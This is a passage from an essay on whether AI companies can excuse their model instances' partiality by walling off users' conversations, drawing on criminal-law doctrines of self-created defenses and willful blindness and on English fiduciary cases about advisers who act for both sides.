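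Robinson would let even the schemer keep his defense for burning the farm, but punish him for starting the original fire with that plan in mind. Once the fire is approaching the town, everybody has reason to want the firebreak, whoever makes it. If the law refused the schemer a defense for making it, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farm's owner could lawfully stop him. Two people could also burn the same field side by side and, absurdly, one would be justified and the other a criminal.

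The schemer's liability depends on his state of mind when he started the fire. If he meant to get the farm burned, he is liable for burning it intentionally. If he knew only that the farm might burn, he is liable for recklessness. If he was not even negligent about that risk, he is liable only for any other offense he may have committed, such as carelessly damaging some trees.

Robinson gives an example of self-imposed ignorance in which a police officer with poor eyesight decides not to wear his glasses at work. While arresting a man, he sincerely but mistakenly believes that the man is threatening his life with a gun, and shoots him dead. Robinson would ask whether the officer was aware, when he left his glasses off, that he might make a mistake like this and what it could lead to. If so, he may be guilty of reckless homicide, even though the mistake was honest.

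Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, holds that such cases raise no theoretical problem as long as one judges the earlier and later acts separately. In Alexander's example, Alice blows up a dam, knowing that she will then have to divert the river onto her enemy's farm to keep it from flooding a town. Diverting the river is still right, and arguably her duty because she put the town in danger, but she remains guilty of blowing up the dam.

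Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, notes that most theorists accept some version of this approach, while the law mostly just takes the defense away. Christopher sides with the law and poses a puzzle for the theorists. Suppose a man taunts someone into attacking him so that he can kill the attacker in self-defense. Taunting and killing in self-defense are both lawful, and the taunter intends to do only what is lawful, so it is unclear where the crime comes from. Finkelstein and Katz similarly argue that if each act is judged strictly on its own, the schemer is only causing himself to do something legitimate later.

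Robinson's answer to the firebreak case is that nothing justified burning anybody's farm before the man started the fire. He caused two harms by starting it, the forest fire and the loss of the farm, and the second was necessary only because of the first. An act can be the best one available in a situation that nobody should have created. Carl's instance may have done as well as it could with what it had, but the wall still helped cause Dora to lose her appointment.

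### The instance and its designers

Judging the two acts separately also deals with the gap between premises 3 and 4. Robinson's schemer is liable whether he burns the farm himself or gets others to burn it. Likewise, a man who uses a hypnotist to bring about his wife's death is guilty whether he or someone else is hypnotized. It therefore matters less whether a company and its instances count as one agent. Either way, we can excuse the partial conduct and still ask the company to justify the wall.

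It would make little difference if the instance were itself a free agent. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person who intentionally creates the conditions for someone else's free action, and thereby causes it, can be fully to blame for it, though others may be to blame too. So the designers could not escape blame just because Carl's instance made its own decision to click.

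An instance that never received Dora's words has a good defense, like an officer whose employer has locked up his glasses and sent him out anyway. It would be in a worse position if it had been able to look, or if it had avoided confirming a suspicion. The law of willful blindness is relevant to that case.

The designers' position is different. In one respect they have less of an excuse than Alice, because she cannot restore the dam once she has blown it up, whereas the company can take down the wall at any time. Each day it leaves the wall in place, it makes a new choice. Robinson allows for this in his example of an epileptic who fails to take his medicine and injures two people in an elevator during a seizure. The man did not cause his epilepsy, but he is responsible for failing to control it if he knew the danger. Similarly, managers who inherit a wall from earlier engineers still have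 to decide whether to keep it.

Alexander holds that culpability depends on the risks a person believes she is creating and the reasons she believes there are for taking them. The designers know that some of their users compete with one another, so whether they are to blame for the results depends largely on whether they have a good enough reason for walling off conversations. An executive who says, "If our instances can't see the other side, nobody can complain when they fight for our customers," would be close to the schemer with the matches. A company that walls off conversations to protect medical secrets, while knowing that somebody like Dora will occasionally lose out, also knowingly creates a risk, but it does so for a different purpose.

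### A chosen limit that does justify

Premise 4 is too strong. Finkelstein and Katz describe a man who sees a painting he hates, buys it and destroys it. Before the sale, he would have been destroying someone else's property. He deliberately created the condition that made the act lawful, yet he committed no crime, because the seller agreed to the sale and took his money. Similarly, a surgeon who has begun an operation may ignore a call from another patient. She made herself unavailable by choosing to operate, but nobody thinks she must be ready to leave in the middle. If she had scheduled an unnecessary operation just to avoid the call, people would think differently.

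These examples suggest a more modest version of the premise: a limit that someone chose and could remove justifies the conduct it makes necessary only if imposing and keeping the limit is justified for some reason other than that it excuses the conduct. The buyer of the painting and the busy surgeon meet this condition, but the man who starts a forest fire to burn a farm does not.

Finkelstein and Katz describe how the German legal theorist Joachim Hruschka reached a related result by a different route. He holds that besides the duty not to burn other people's property, there is a separate duty not to put oneself in a position where one will have to. Someone who breaches the second duty and then does the harm forfeits the excuse. Finkelstein and Katz think this is perhaps the most promising approach, but they ask how it would excuse the man with the painting, who also created his own defense.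 The theory gives no clear account of when creating a defense is a breach. For an AI company, the corresponding question is when building a wall breaches a duty to the people on the other side of it, and answering that again requires looking at what the wall is for.

Finkelstein and Katz would judge the wall and the partiality together, as parts of one plan. If the whole plan is bad, the later act may be bad too, even if it would look innocent on its own. That seems right for Alice, who had the whole plan in mind when she diverted the river. It fits Carl's instance less well, because the plan, if there was one, belonged to the company. Even if the company can't plead ignorance for what its instances do, an instance that was trying to get Carl an appointment may be blameless.

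### When the wall and the partiality support each other

A company argues in a circle if it uses its instances' ignorance to justify the partiality that the ignorance was meant to produce. Suppose it says that Carl's instance may disregard Dora because it cannot see her conversation, and that it cannot see her conversation because the company wants every instance to focus only on its own user. The company then says this focus is acceptable, even when people like Dora are affected, because no instance can see the other conversations. This explanation relies on the limit it is supposed to justify, and it doesn't identify any benefit that offsets Dora's lost appointment.

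Mutual support is not always a fault. Each driver in Britain has an excellent reason to keep left because the other drivers do, and they have the same reason. This is harmless because the practice as a whole prevents collisions, which is worthwhile whichever side people drive on. Driving on the right would work equally well, as it does in France, but it would be dangerous if everybody chose a side each morning.

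Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose the figures below measure how well a booking system serves all the clinic's patients together:

| | Instances favor their own users | Instances weigh everyone's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 6 | 4 |
| No wall | 3 | 9 |

With a wall, instances that try to be impartial do worse than partial ones, because they have to guess about patients they cannot see. Without a wall, partial instances do worse still, because they use other patients' details to get ahead of those patients. The wall and the partiality together score 6, and changing only one of them makes things worse. Each therefore seems to justify the other, yet the patients would do best, at 9, if the company gave up both.

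For house sales the last figure might be 5 instead of 9, since buyers and sellers who expected the model to disclose their price limits would probably stop revealing them to it. The wall and the partiality together, at 6, would then be the best arrangement available. The wall and the partiality support each other equally well in both cases, so that support doesn't show whether the arrangement is good. To judge that, we have to compare it with having neither, and count what people gain from the wall besides a partial adviser, such as being able to describe their symptoms or finances in confidence.

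With premise 4 in its more modest form, the bootstrapping objection proves only that where the case for partiality rests on ignorance, the wall cannot be the whole case. An instance's partiality may still be justified, but the company also needs an independent justification, a reason for the wall that would hold even if the wall did not excuse partiality. That reason must be strong enough to outweigh what people like Dora lose, just as a threat must be proportionate to what it protects. If the company can tell her only that Carl's instance didn't know about her, she has a fair complaint, which she should take to the company.

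## Willful blindness in criminal and copyright law

Many crimes require knowledge. Someone who carries a friend's suitcase through customs may commit no offense if he doesn't know it contains heroin. This gives a dishonest courier a reason not to open the suitcase, since he can then swear truthfully he never knew. Judges have responded by treating people who deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion as if they had confirmed it. If the same reasoning applied to a company that walls off its instances from one another, the company could not answer Dora by saying it never knew she wanted the appointment.

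### The car from Tijuana

The leading American case began in a bar in Tijuana, where a stranger offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused, but Jewell took the car. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in it. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the people at the border wouldn't find anything either. At his trial he admitted seeing "a void" in the trunk and not investigating it. A secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat held 110 pounds of marijuana.

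In *United States v. Jewell*, Jewell was convicted under a law that punished only people who imported drugs "knowingly". The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict him even if he was not aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Browning (1976), writing for nine of the thirteen judges who heard the appeal, upheld the conviction. He argued that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" many things they are less than certain about. He also thought that drug traffickers would exploit a rule that required certainty.

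Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court, dissented. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may be determined to take it home without finding out what is inside, yet he is entirely innocent because nothing suggests to him that it contains drugs. Kennedy thought the jury should have had to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and to acquit him if he actually believed it did not. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the wording the court now recommends to trial judges, includes both points.

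The US Supreme Court extended the doctrine to civil patent cases in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha's president knew that fryers made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. He hired a lawyer to check whether the new fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company. The justices could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

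They held that a person is willfully blind to a fact if he:

1. believes there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that test because it would cover people who knew only of a risk and took no active steps to stay ignorant. Under their definitions, someone who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is negligent. Only a person who meets both parts of the justices' own test can "almost be said to have actually known".

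### What makes avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Browning's claim that the two are equally blameworthy is known as the equal culpability thesis. Sarch (2019) states it precisely in *Criminally Ignorant*. Suppose two people commit the same forbidden act in identical circumstances, except that one knows the fact that makes it criminal and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The thesis is that the ignorant one is at least as culpable as the other.

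The circumstances must be identical because some people commit crimes knowingly and still deserve little blame. Sarch gives the example of a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. If being as culpable as she is were enough, a slightly careless accountant with a crooked client could count as a knowing fraudster.

Even in its precise form, the thesis is not obviously true. In *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons imagines two couriers, one almost certain that a package contains drugs and one who thinks there is a 20% chance. Other things being equal, the first is more culpable because he is willing to act at a much higher risk of doing wrong. A willfully blind person is less sure than someone who knows, so for the two to be equally culpable, something else must add to the willfully blind person's culpability, and legal theorists disagree about what it is.

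In 1994, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender focused on the person's motive. On their definition, which Simons quotes, a willfully ignorant person has good reason to suspect a fact, doesn't use quick and ordinary means of checking it, and wants to remain ignorant to escape blame if caught. Pentalpha's president fits this definition well. Several federal courts have required a motive of this kind, but the Ninth Circuit does not. Sarch also rejects the requirement, partly because motive normally doesn't affect guilt in criminal law. For example, a thief who steals to impress a girlfriend is as guilty of theft as one who steals out of greed.

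On David Luban's account, blame depends on what the person would have done with the knowledge. If Jewell would have driven the car to Los Angeles even after opening the compartment, his ignorance made no difference to what he was willing to do, and it is hard to see why it should reduce his blame. If he would have handed back the keys, he seems less bad than a courier who knows what the compartment holds. This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what Jewell would have done, and he has every reason to say that he would have refused.

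*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defense lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it. The lawyers ask instead what evidence the police might have, and they cut the client off if he seems too eager to confess. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, used a similar example in another dissent, in *Global-Tech* (2011). He thought it was not obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie.

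In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), Deborah Hellman argues that a defense lawyer who suspects that his client will commit perjury can be justified in not finding out, as can a doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain. A doctor who investigated every patient would find some drug dealers, but would also interrogate many people in real pain. Hellman therefore proposes that contrived ignorance is culpable only when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. She also argues that the motive account cannot distinguish the lawyer from the drug courier. The lawyer, after all, may want very much to be able to say that he didn't know.

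Sarch argues against all three of these accounts in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) and bases his own on a duty of reasonable investigation. On this view, people who suspect they may be doing something criminal sometimes have a duty to find out before going ahead, and they are culpable in the relevant way if they breach it. Jewell could have examined the void or refused the job.

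Hellman's and Sarch's accounts often agree, because someone with a good reason not to look will seldom have a duty to look. In an example of Sarch's that Simons recounts, a drug manufacturer suspects that its product may seriously harm a few patients, but declines to study the risk because the delay would deprive many others of a very useful drug. If that decision is only slightly wrong, Hellman's test would apparently still treat the manufacturer like one that knows the drug will hurt those patients, which seems too harsh. Sarch can say that the blame depends on how serious the failure to investigate was, but he then has to explain how much investigation people owe one another.

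### How people judge those who avoid finding out

*A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews psychology experiments that tested some of these ideas on ordinary people. Participants generally blame people who chose to stay ignorant more than people who were ignorant by accident, but less than people who knew. So most participants apparently don't accept the equal culpability thesis in its unrestricted form.

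People judging willful ignorance seem to consider what the person would have done had he known, as Luban's account would suggest. In one experiment, participants judged a chief executive who had launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. They thought he was more likely to have launched it even had he known if he had chosen not to find out. When the researchers specified what he would have done with the information, whether he had chosen his ignorance mattered less to participants.

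Other results also fit a duty to make a reasonable effort to find out. Participants blamed willfully ignorant people less when the information was hard to get, and they held ignorant people less responsible for a bad outcome if they had shown that they wanted to know. A company that tried to find out whether its walls were hurting people would presumably be judged less harshly too, even if it learned little.

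Motives also matter. In another experiment, participants predicted how defendants would behave if they could divide some money between themselves and someone else. They expected the willfully ignorant defendants to steal and the unsuspecting ones to share fairly. Studies of real behavior give this expectation some support. When people dividing money can avoid learning what the other person will receive, they make selfish choices more often.

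Kirfel and colleagues suggest that people may approve of chosen ignorance when it keeps a decision impartial, though they leave this for future research. Counting on that approval for the wall between Ana and Ben would be risky, because the wall leaves each instance free to take sides.

### One manager, four verdicts

All four accounts start with someone who suspects something. Normally, nobody at the company that advises Ana and Ben knows that they are dealing with each other. But suppose a routine security check finds the same street address in two user accounts, and a manager who hears about it thinks it very likely that one user is selling a house to the other. She could confirm this in a minute, but she tells her staff not to look into it. Suppose also that she would have a duty to warn Ana and Ben if she knew the company was advising both sides. That is debatable, but if she would owe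 them nothing even with full knowledge, her ignorance can hardly make her guilty.

Her reasons for not looking could vary. The table shows when each account would make her as blameworthy as a manager who knew and kept quiet:

| The manager's situation | Husak and Callender: motive | Luban: what she would have done | Hellman: justification | Sarch: duty to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company promised users that staff would not read their conversations. She respects this, and would have warned both users if she had known. | No | No | No | No |
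| The company made the same promise, but she only wants to be able to deny knowing. She would have warned nobody. | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| The company made no promise. She wants to be able to deny knowing, but would have warned both if she had known. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company made no promise. She can't be bothered to check, but would have warned both if she had known. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

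In the second case, the manager does the right thing for a bad reason. The promise gives her a good reason not to read the conversations, but she doesn't care about the promise. Whether Hellman should excuse her depends on whether a reason can justify a decision if the person who made the decision ignored it. Ben has little to complain about, since the company kept its word to him. But it would be natural to think less of the manager, and unwise to trust her with future decisions about privacy.

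The lazy manager in the last case shows a weakness in the first two accounts. She had no wish to deceive anyone and would have acted well if she had known. But she seriously suspected that two customers needed a warning, and she wouldn't spend a minute looking into it.

Each "yes" means only that she is as culpable as a manager who knew. If a company may openly advise both sides through separate instances, a manager who knows and says nothing does no wrong, and neither does one who avoids finding out. That could well be true of Ana and Ben, since a human lawyer who overheard Ben's limit in a café would still be on Ana's side. It is less likely to be true of Carl and Dora, because a manager who knew that Carl was about to take the appointment Dora needed could hardly defend herself by saying that his instance had clicked first.

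The four accounts can also apply to the executives who decided to build the wall. Husak and Callender would ask whether the executives built it to avoid blame. Luban would ask whether they would have let the instances take sides even if they could see every conflict, and Sarch would ask whether the company owed its users some check for conflicts. Hellman's account is closest to the conclusion about bootstrapping, because both require a good reason for the ignorance itself.

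### Blindness as a product feature

Jewell avoided learning one fact about one car, while John Deep, who ran a service called Aimster, gave away software that kept him from knowing what any of his users were doing.

Aimster let users of instant messaging services, such as AOL's, swap files. When a user typed in the name of a song, Aimster's server searched the computers of other users who were online, and a computer that had the song sent that user a copy directly. The software encrypted everything users sent one another. When record companies and other copyright owners sued, Aimster's founder, Johnny Deep, argued that he could not be liable for helping people infringe copyright, because the encryption kept him from knowing which songs they were copying.

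Writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, Posner (2003) rejected this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*. He wrote that willful blindness is knowledge in copyright law, as it is in the law generally, and compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while others made the exchange. Posner had little doubt about what Deep suspected. Aimster's tutorial gave only copyrighted music as examples of what people might share, including music that the industry had already told Aimster its users were infringing. The business made its money from a club that charged $4.95 a month for easy access to the 40 most popular songs, which were invariably under copyright.

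But Posner did not condemn encryption itself. He wrote that it "fosters privacy", which he thought was good for society on the whole, despite some drawbacks. AOL was then testing an encrypted version of its own messaging service, which some industries and federal agencies wanted. A company that offers encryption does not become liable just because some customers use it to hide unlawful copying. He argued that a company that would otherwise be liable cannot escape liability by using encryption to keep itself from learning what its service is used for.

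Posner suggested innocent uses that Deep might have proved, such as friends exchanging dirty jokes they wanted to keep private, or a traveler downloading a copy of a CD he had left at home. Deep had no evidence that anyone used Aimster in these ways, and Posner thought Deep had made such evidence harder to find by encrypting the messages. Posner called this a "self-inflicted wound". The court was deciding only whether to keep Aimster shut down until a trial, so it needed to find that the copyright owners would probably win.

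Posner's discussion of the encryption's purpose is the part of the opinion most relevant to confidentiality walls. He noted that Deep had not shown that encryption "effective against the service provider itself" added important value or saved significant cost. Encryption that keeps out eavesdroppers has an obvious use, but Deep also had to explain what users gained when Aimster could not see what they were sharing. An AI company could likewise have to justify each part of its wall. It could easily explain why Ana's instance should not receive Ben's limit, but it might have more trouble explaining why it won't run an automatic check that tells both users only that they may have a conflict. Ben could infer from even that warning, though, that Ana was probably using the same model.

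Deep had made himself unable to read the messages, whereas the AI company stores Ben's conversation and can open it. The company has kept its instances more ignorant than itself. Sarch argues that this doesn't necessarily excuse a company. If employees culpably keep colleagues ignorant, he thinks the law may treat the firm as having the missing knowledge. An instance is not an employee, but the argument seems to apply to it too, because otherwise a firm could do wrong through whichever part of it knew least. However, the argument applies only when the ignorance is culpably imposed. Firms keep their staff ignorant of one another's medical records for good reasons, and nobody treats those firms as if they had told everyone.

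### American copyright law after *Cox*

*Aimster* is no longer a safe guide to American law after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for them had sent Cox 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its customers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the justices unanimously decided that Cox was not liable for contributing to its users' infringement.

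Under the majority's rule, a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing that customers infringe and doing too little about it is not enough. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had for over 50 years held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Two of the nine justices would have kept that standard but applied it more narrowly.

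The new rule makes willful blindness much less important in cases of this kind. Even if Deep's blindness counted as knowledge, that would no longer be enough to make him liable. He would probably still lose, because his tutorial encouraged infringement and he could not show that anyone used Aimster for anything else. Other internet providers have benefited. In *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, Van der Sar reports that the provider RCN says its case is the only one of its type the major labels are still pursuing. The decision does not affect criminal cases like Jewell's. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* reports that the justices also narrowed liability for other people's infringement in a patent case that term, while trademark law keeps an older and potentially broader rule.

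But *Cox* is weak evidence about blame. The majority reasoned largely that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that judges should be slow to extend such liability beyond what earlier cases allowed. *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony* (Sprigman, 2026) criticizes the decision for treating alike conduct that most people would blame to very different degrees.

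Sprigman prefers to ask whether the provider can stop people from misusing its technology without also compromising its legitimate uses, a question that the legal scholars Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson found implicit in the decision. YouTube can do this by watching a video after it receives a complaint and taking it down. Cox cannot, because complaints arrive after the transmission is over and Cox has no reliable way to tell lawful transmissions from unlawful ones.

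An AI company is somewhere in between. It has the text of its users' conversations, so like YouTube it can check a particular complaint. But nobody will complain about a conflict nobody has noticed, and to find Ana and Ben the company would have to search the conversations of a great many people who are not in conflict with anyone. That search would compromise the privacy that makes the service useful to them.

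The company also compares badly with both because its own instance gives the advice that costs Ben money, whereas Cox's customers did the infringing themselves. American copyright law has a separate rule, vicarious liability, for people who have the right and ability to supervise an infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Posner's example is a dance hall whose bands play songs without permission. The owner may be liable if he makes no reasonable effort to prevent this, whether or not he knows what they are playing. Similarly, an employer often has to pay for harm that employees do at work. *Cox* did not decide any question about vicarious liability. If an AI company's responsibility for its instances resembles the dance hall owner's, the company gains little from ignorance, because its liability does not depend on what it knows.

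### A wall that precedes suspicion

A confidentiality wall differs from Jewell's behavior in three ways. It is general, separating every user from every other, whereas Jewell avoided looking into one void. The company also built it before suspecting anything about Ana and Ben, so in closing off their conversations it resembled Kennedy's child with the package. Finally, the wall hides welcome and unwelcome facts alike, whereas Pentalpha withheld from its lawyer the one fact that would have caused trouble. The wall hides Dora's symptoms from Carl's instance, but it also hides Ben's limit from Ana's instance, which might have used it, and people who want only an excuse don't usually give up information that would help them.

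These differences matter, but *Aimster* shows that they cannot be decisive. Aimster's encryption was also general. It was in place before users copied any songs, and it hid lawful exchanges as well as infringing ones. The court still treated Deep as knowing, because he had good reason to think that nearly everyone using the service was infringing.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a model advises on a million house sales a year, and that in one sale out of every 10,000 it advises both sides. If the sales are independent, and $q$ is the chance of a conflict in any one of $n$ sales, then

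$$P(\text{at least one conflict}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.0001$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the company should expect about 100 conflicts a year and can be practically certain of at least one. But for any particular sale, such as Ana's, the probability is only 0.01%. The first part of the *Global-Tech* test requires a belief that the fact is highly probable. The company believes it highly probable that some of its users will have a conflict, but not that Ana and Ben will. For Deep, $q$ was close to 1, so he could be fairly confident about any given user.

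A company with a respectable product can also be in Deep's position. If it supplies the advice tool for a property website, and the site offers the tool to both the buyer and the seller of every house, the company has good reason to expect a conflict in each sale. It would not help the company to point out that the wall was in place before the conflict arose.

Where conflicts are rare, a critic can reply that a company can foresee a harmful pattern without knowing about any single case. It knows that some people like Dora will lose appointments, just as a car manufacturer knows that some drivers will crash. The law is reluctant to treat this sort of knowledge as guilty. Posner says that a shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution, even if he knows that some of his customers are prostitutes. Ochoa explains that the statute protecting websites from liability for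 what users post does not require them to monitor their users, and courts have held that a site's duty to remove material begins only when it is aware of specific infringements.

Still, a person can be reckless about a pattern, and Sarch argues that repeatedly and recklessly keeping oneself ignorant is sometimes as bad as knowing. Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and whether the risk to people like Dora is unjustified depends on what the wall achieves for everyone else. Risking 100 awkward house sales a year might be very reasonable if it keeps a million conversations private, but risking 100 late cancer diagnoses would need a much better defense.

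A company can also learn about such patterns without reading anyone's conversations. It could invent patients with different symptoms, have instances compete for a simulated clinic's appointments, and count how often the sickest patient loses. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did something similar with invented buyers and sellers. Confidentiality is no reason to avoid such a test, because the patients don't exist. In *Criminally Ignorant*, the chief executive of the fictional company CarCo suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. He turns down an investigation because he would rather spend the money on the new headquarters, and he orders his advisers never to mention the subject again. An AI company that suspected its walls were hurting patients and refused to run the simulation would be acting much like him, even if it had good reasons for keeping Dora's conversation private.

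## Firms that act for both sides behind an internal barrier

Lawyers, accountants and estate agents took on clients with opposing interests long before AI companies did. Judges have therefore often had to decide whether an adviser who withheld information from one client may defend himself by saying that he was keeping it secret for another.

Under the general rule, as the UK Supreme Court (2014) restated it, an agent must not put himself where his duty and his own interest may conflict, because he has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust and confidence. If he acts for two principals whose interests may conflict, he breaches his duty of loyalty unless both have given informed consent.

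### A builder and a fraudster with the same solicitors

Neil Bromage left prison in March 1990 after serving a sentence for fraudulent trading and two other offenses connected with his bankruptcy. Barker Booth & Eastwood, a firm of solicitors in Blackpool, had defended him. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood (A Firm)* (2002), Bromage then proposed a deal to a property developer named Hilton, who would buy land near Preston, build six flats on it and sell them to Bromage. The two men went to see Kevin Gorman, the partner who had handled Bromage's defense. At their third meeting, Gorman told Hilton that he could not act for both of them and suggested Barry Scott, a junior employee of the same firm.

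Hilton agreed to pay £85,000 for the land and to sell the finished flats to Bromage for £351,000. In a third contract, which Hilton knew nothing about, Bromage agreed to resell them to a Mr. Riley for £390,000. The firm lent Bromage the deposit. Hilton borrowed from his bank to buy the land and build, but by the time he finished, in November 1991, Riley had disappeared and Bromage could not pay. The bank later sold the flats for £180,000, about half of what Bromage had agreed to pay, and Hilton's business collapsed.

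Hilton sued the firm for not warning him about Bromage. Both sides accepted that a warning would have breached the firm's duty to Bromage. Bromage's convictions were on the public record, so they were not strictly secret, but a solicitor is not supposed to volunteer such things against his own client. The trial judge found that Hilton would have refused the deal if he had known, but still decided for the firm. In his view, its only breach was to go on acting for Hilton, and if it had sent him to an independent solicitor, that solicitor would have known nothing about Bromage either. The Court of Appeal also decided for the firm, reasoning that Hilton's contract with it implicitly excluded any duty to disclose what it had to keep confidential.

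The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* (2005). According to Estates Gazette's *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood*, the Lords reasoned that the implied exclusion would have meant that Hilton accepted a lesser duty because his solicitors had already failed in their duty to send him elsewhere. Lord Walker, quoted in the Law Gazette, called the idea that one breach could excuse a later and worse one "contrary to common sense and justice". The Lords did not say that the firm should have betrayed Bromage. A solicitor who takes on two irreconcilable duties owes both, so he may have to keep one client's secret and compensate the other for his silence.

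The Lords were applying a much older case, *Moody v Cox and Hatt* (1917). A solicitor named Hatt and his managing clerk, Cox, were trustees selling a pub and four cottages for £8,400, and Hatt also acted for the buyer, Moody. Cox knew of a valuation below the price and did not mention it. Their defense was that trustees must get the best price they can for their beneficiaries. All three judges rejected this defense. Lord Cozens-Hardy said that a solicitor in this dilemma is there by "his own fault", and that he would have done much better to say, "I cannot accept this business." Another judge, Warrington, noted that Moody knew Hatt had duties to the other side, but had no way of knowing that Hatt was holding back facts.

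This is close to a legal version of the bootstrapping objection, since the adviser cites a limit that he created and could have avoided. It also fits the approach of judging the earlier and later acts separately. Once the firm was acting for both men, silence may have been the right way to treat Bromage, but the firm was still liable for putting itself in that position.

The trial judge's argument would still appeal to an AI company. If Ben had consulted another company's model, it would not have known about Ana's £300,000 either, so he seems to lose nothing from the wall. The Lords rejected this comparison in Hilton's case because they thought the firm owed him a warning, and they measured his loss against what he would have done if warned. The company can use the comparison only if it never had a duty to tell Ben what it knew about Ana, and that depends on what it undertook to do for him.

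### An agent known to have other clients

Horace Kelly owned a house called Caliban on the coast of Bermuda, and a Mr. Brant owned the house next door. Both hired the same estate agents. In April 1985 the agents showed both houses to the American businessman H. Ross Perot. Brant accepted Perot's offer of $2 million, and on the same day Perot offered $2.5 million for Caliban. Kelly asked one of the agents whether Perot would go higher. She said she felt he would not, but that Kelly was free to make a counter-offer. She did not tell him that Perot was buying the house next door. When Kelly found out, he refused to pay the agents' commission of $125,000 and sued them.

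In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, agreed that the estate agents had kept an important fact from Kelly, since a buyer who wants two adjoining properties may pay more than the ordinary price. Kelly still lost. Estate agents have to act for many competing sellers to do their job, and Kelly knew this when he hired them, so the court read into his contract an unspoken term that they could act for rival sellers and keep each seller's secrets.

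Like Barker Booth & Eastwood, the agents had chosen both clients freely and stayed silent about something that mattered. The important difference was that Kelly had hired a business he knew had clients like Brant, whereas Barker Booth & Eastwood should never have taken Hilton on.

*Kelly* may help an AI company when two of its users are rivals, as Kelly and Brant were, because most people who use a popular model know that it has other users. Carl and Dora, who both wanted the clinic's last appointment, are rivals in this sense. But Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of one sale, and their position looks more like an earlier case that the Privy Council distinguished. In that case, insurance brokers arranged a policy for a client and then, when he made a claim, accepted work from the insurers he was claiming against. The brokers obtained a report for the insurers and refused to show it to their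 client. They were in breach because nothing suggested that he had agreed to let them work for his opponents.

In *Fiduciary Duty*, a message to a discussion list for legal scholars, Getzler (2006) thinks the court in *Kelly* inferred Kelly's agreement too quickly, and regards *Hilton* as a correction. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* argues that a client in Kelly's position cannot give fully informed consent, because he does not know what the agent is withholding. That seems right, although people often sensibly agree to such arrangements. Patients, for example, accept that their doctor keeps other patients' secrets, even though they don't know what those secrets are.

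Mondaq raises another problem: such an adviser has to keep what she learned from one client out of her work for another. In one English case it discusses, solicitors acting for a lender knew from earlier work that the loan's guarantor did not pay his bills. A judge held that they did not have to tell the lender, but that, knowing this, they were negligent not to search the bankruptcy records, which would have cost £1. Mondaq argues that the judge was wrong, because acting on a secret against the person who confided it is also a breach of confidence. The solicitors would also have struggled to explain the search to the lender without revealing what they knew.

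An instance that knew Ben's figure but had been told to ignore it would have the same problem. It might be using his secret if it urged Ana to hold out for more than £310,000, or failing her if it told her to accept that amount. If Ana asks whether Ben will go higher when the wall is in place, her instance can truthfully say that it doesn't know, whereas Kelly's agent could not answer him so freely.

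### When a barrier is good enough

The accounting firm KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which managed Brunei's reserves, since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998 it also helped Prince Jefri, the Sultan's brother and the agency's former chairman, with a personal lawsuit. Through that work, 168 KPMG people learned a great deal about what he owned and where he kept it. Within two months of KPMG's last work for him, the agency asked the firm to find out where large sums of its money had gone, and suspicion fell on the prince. KPMG took the job without telling him or asking for his consent (*Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)*, House of Lords, 1998).

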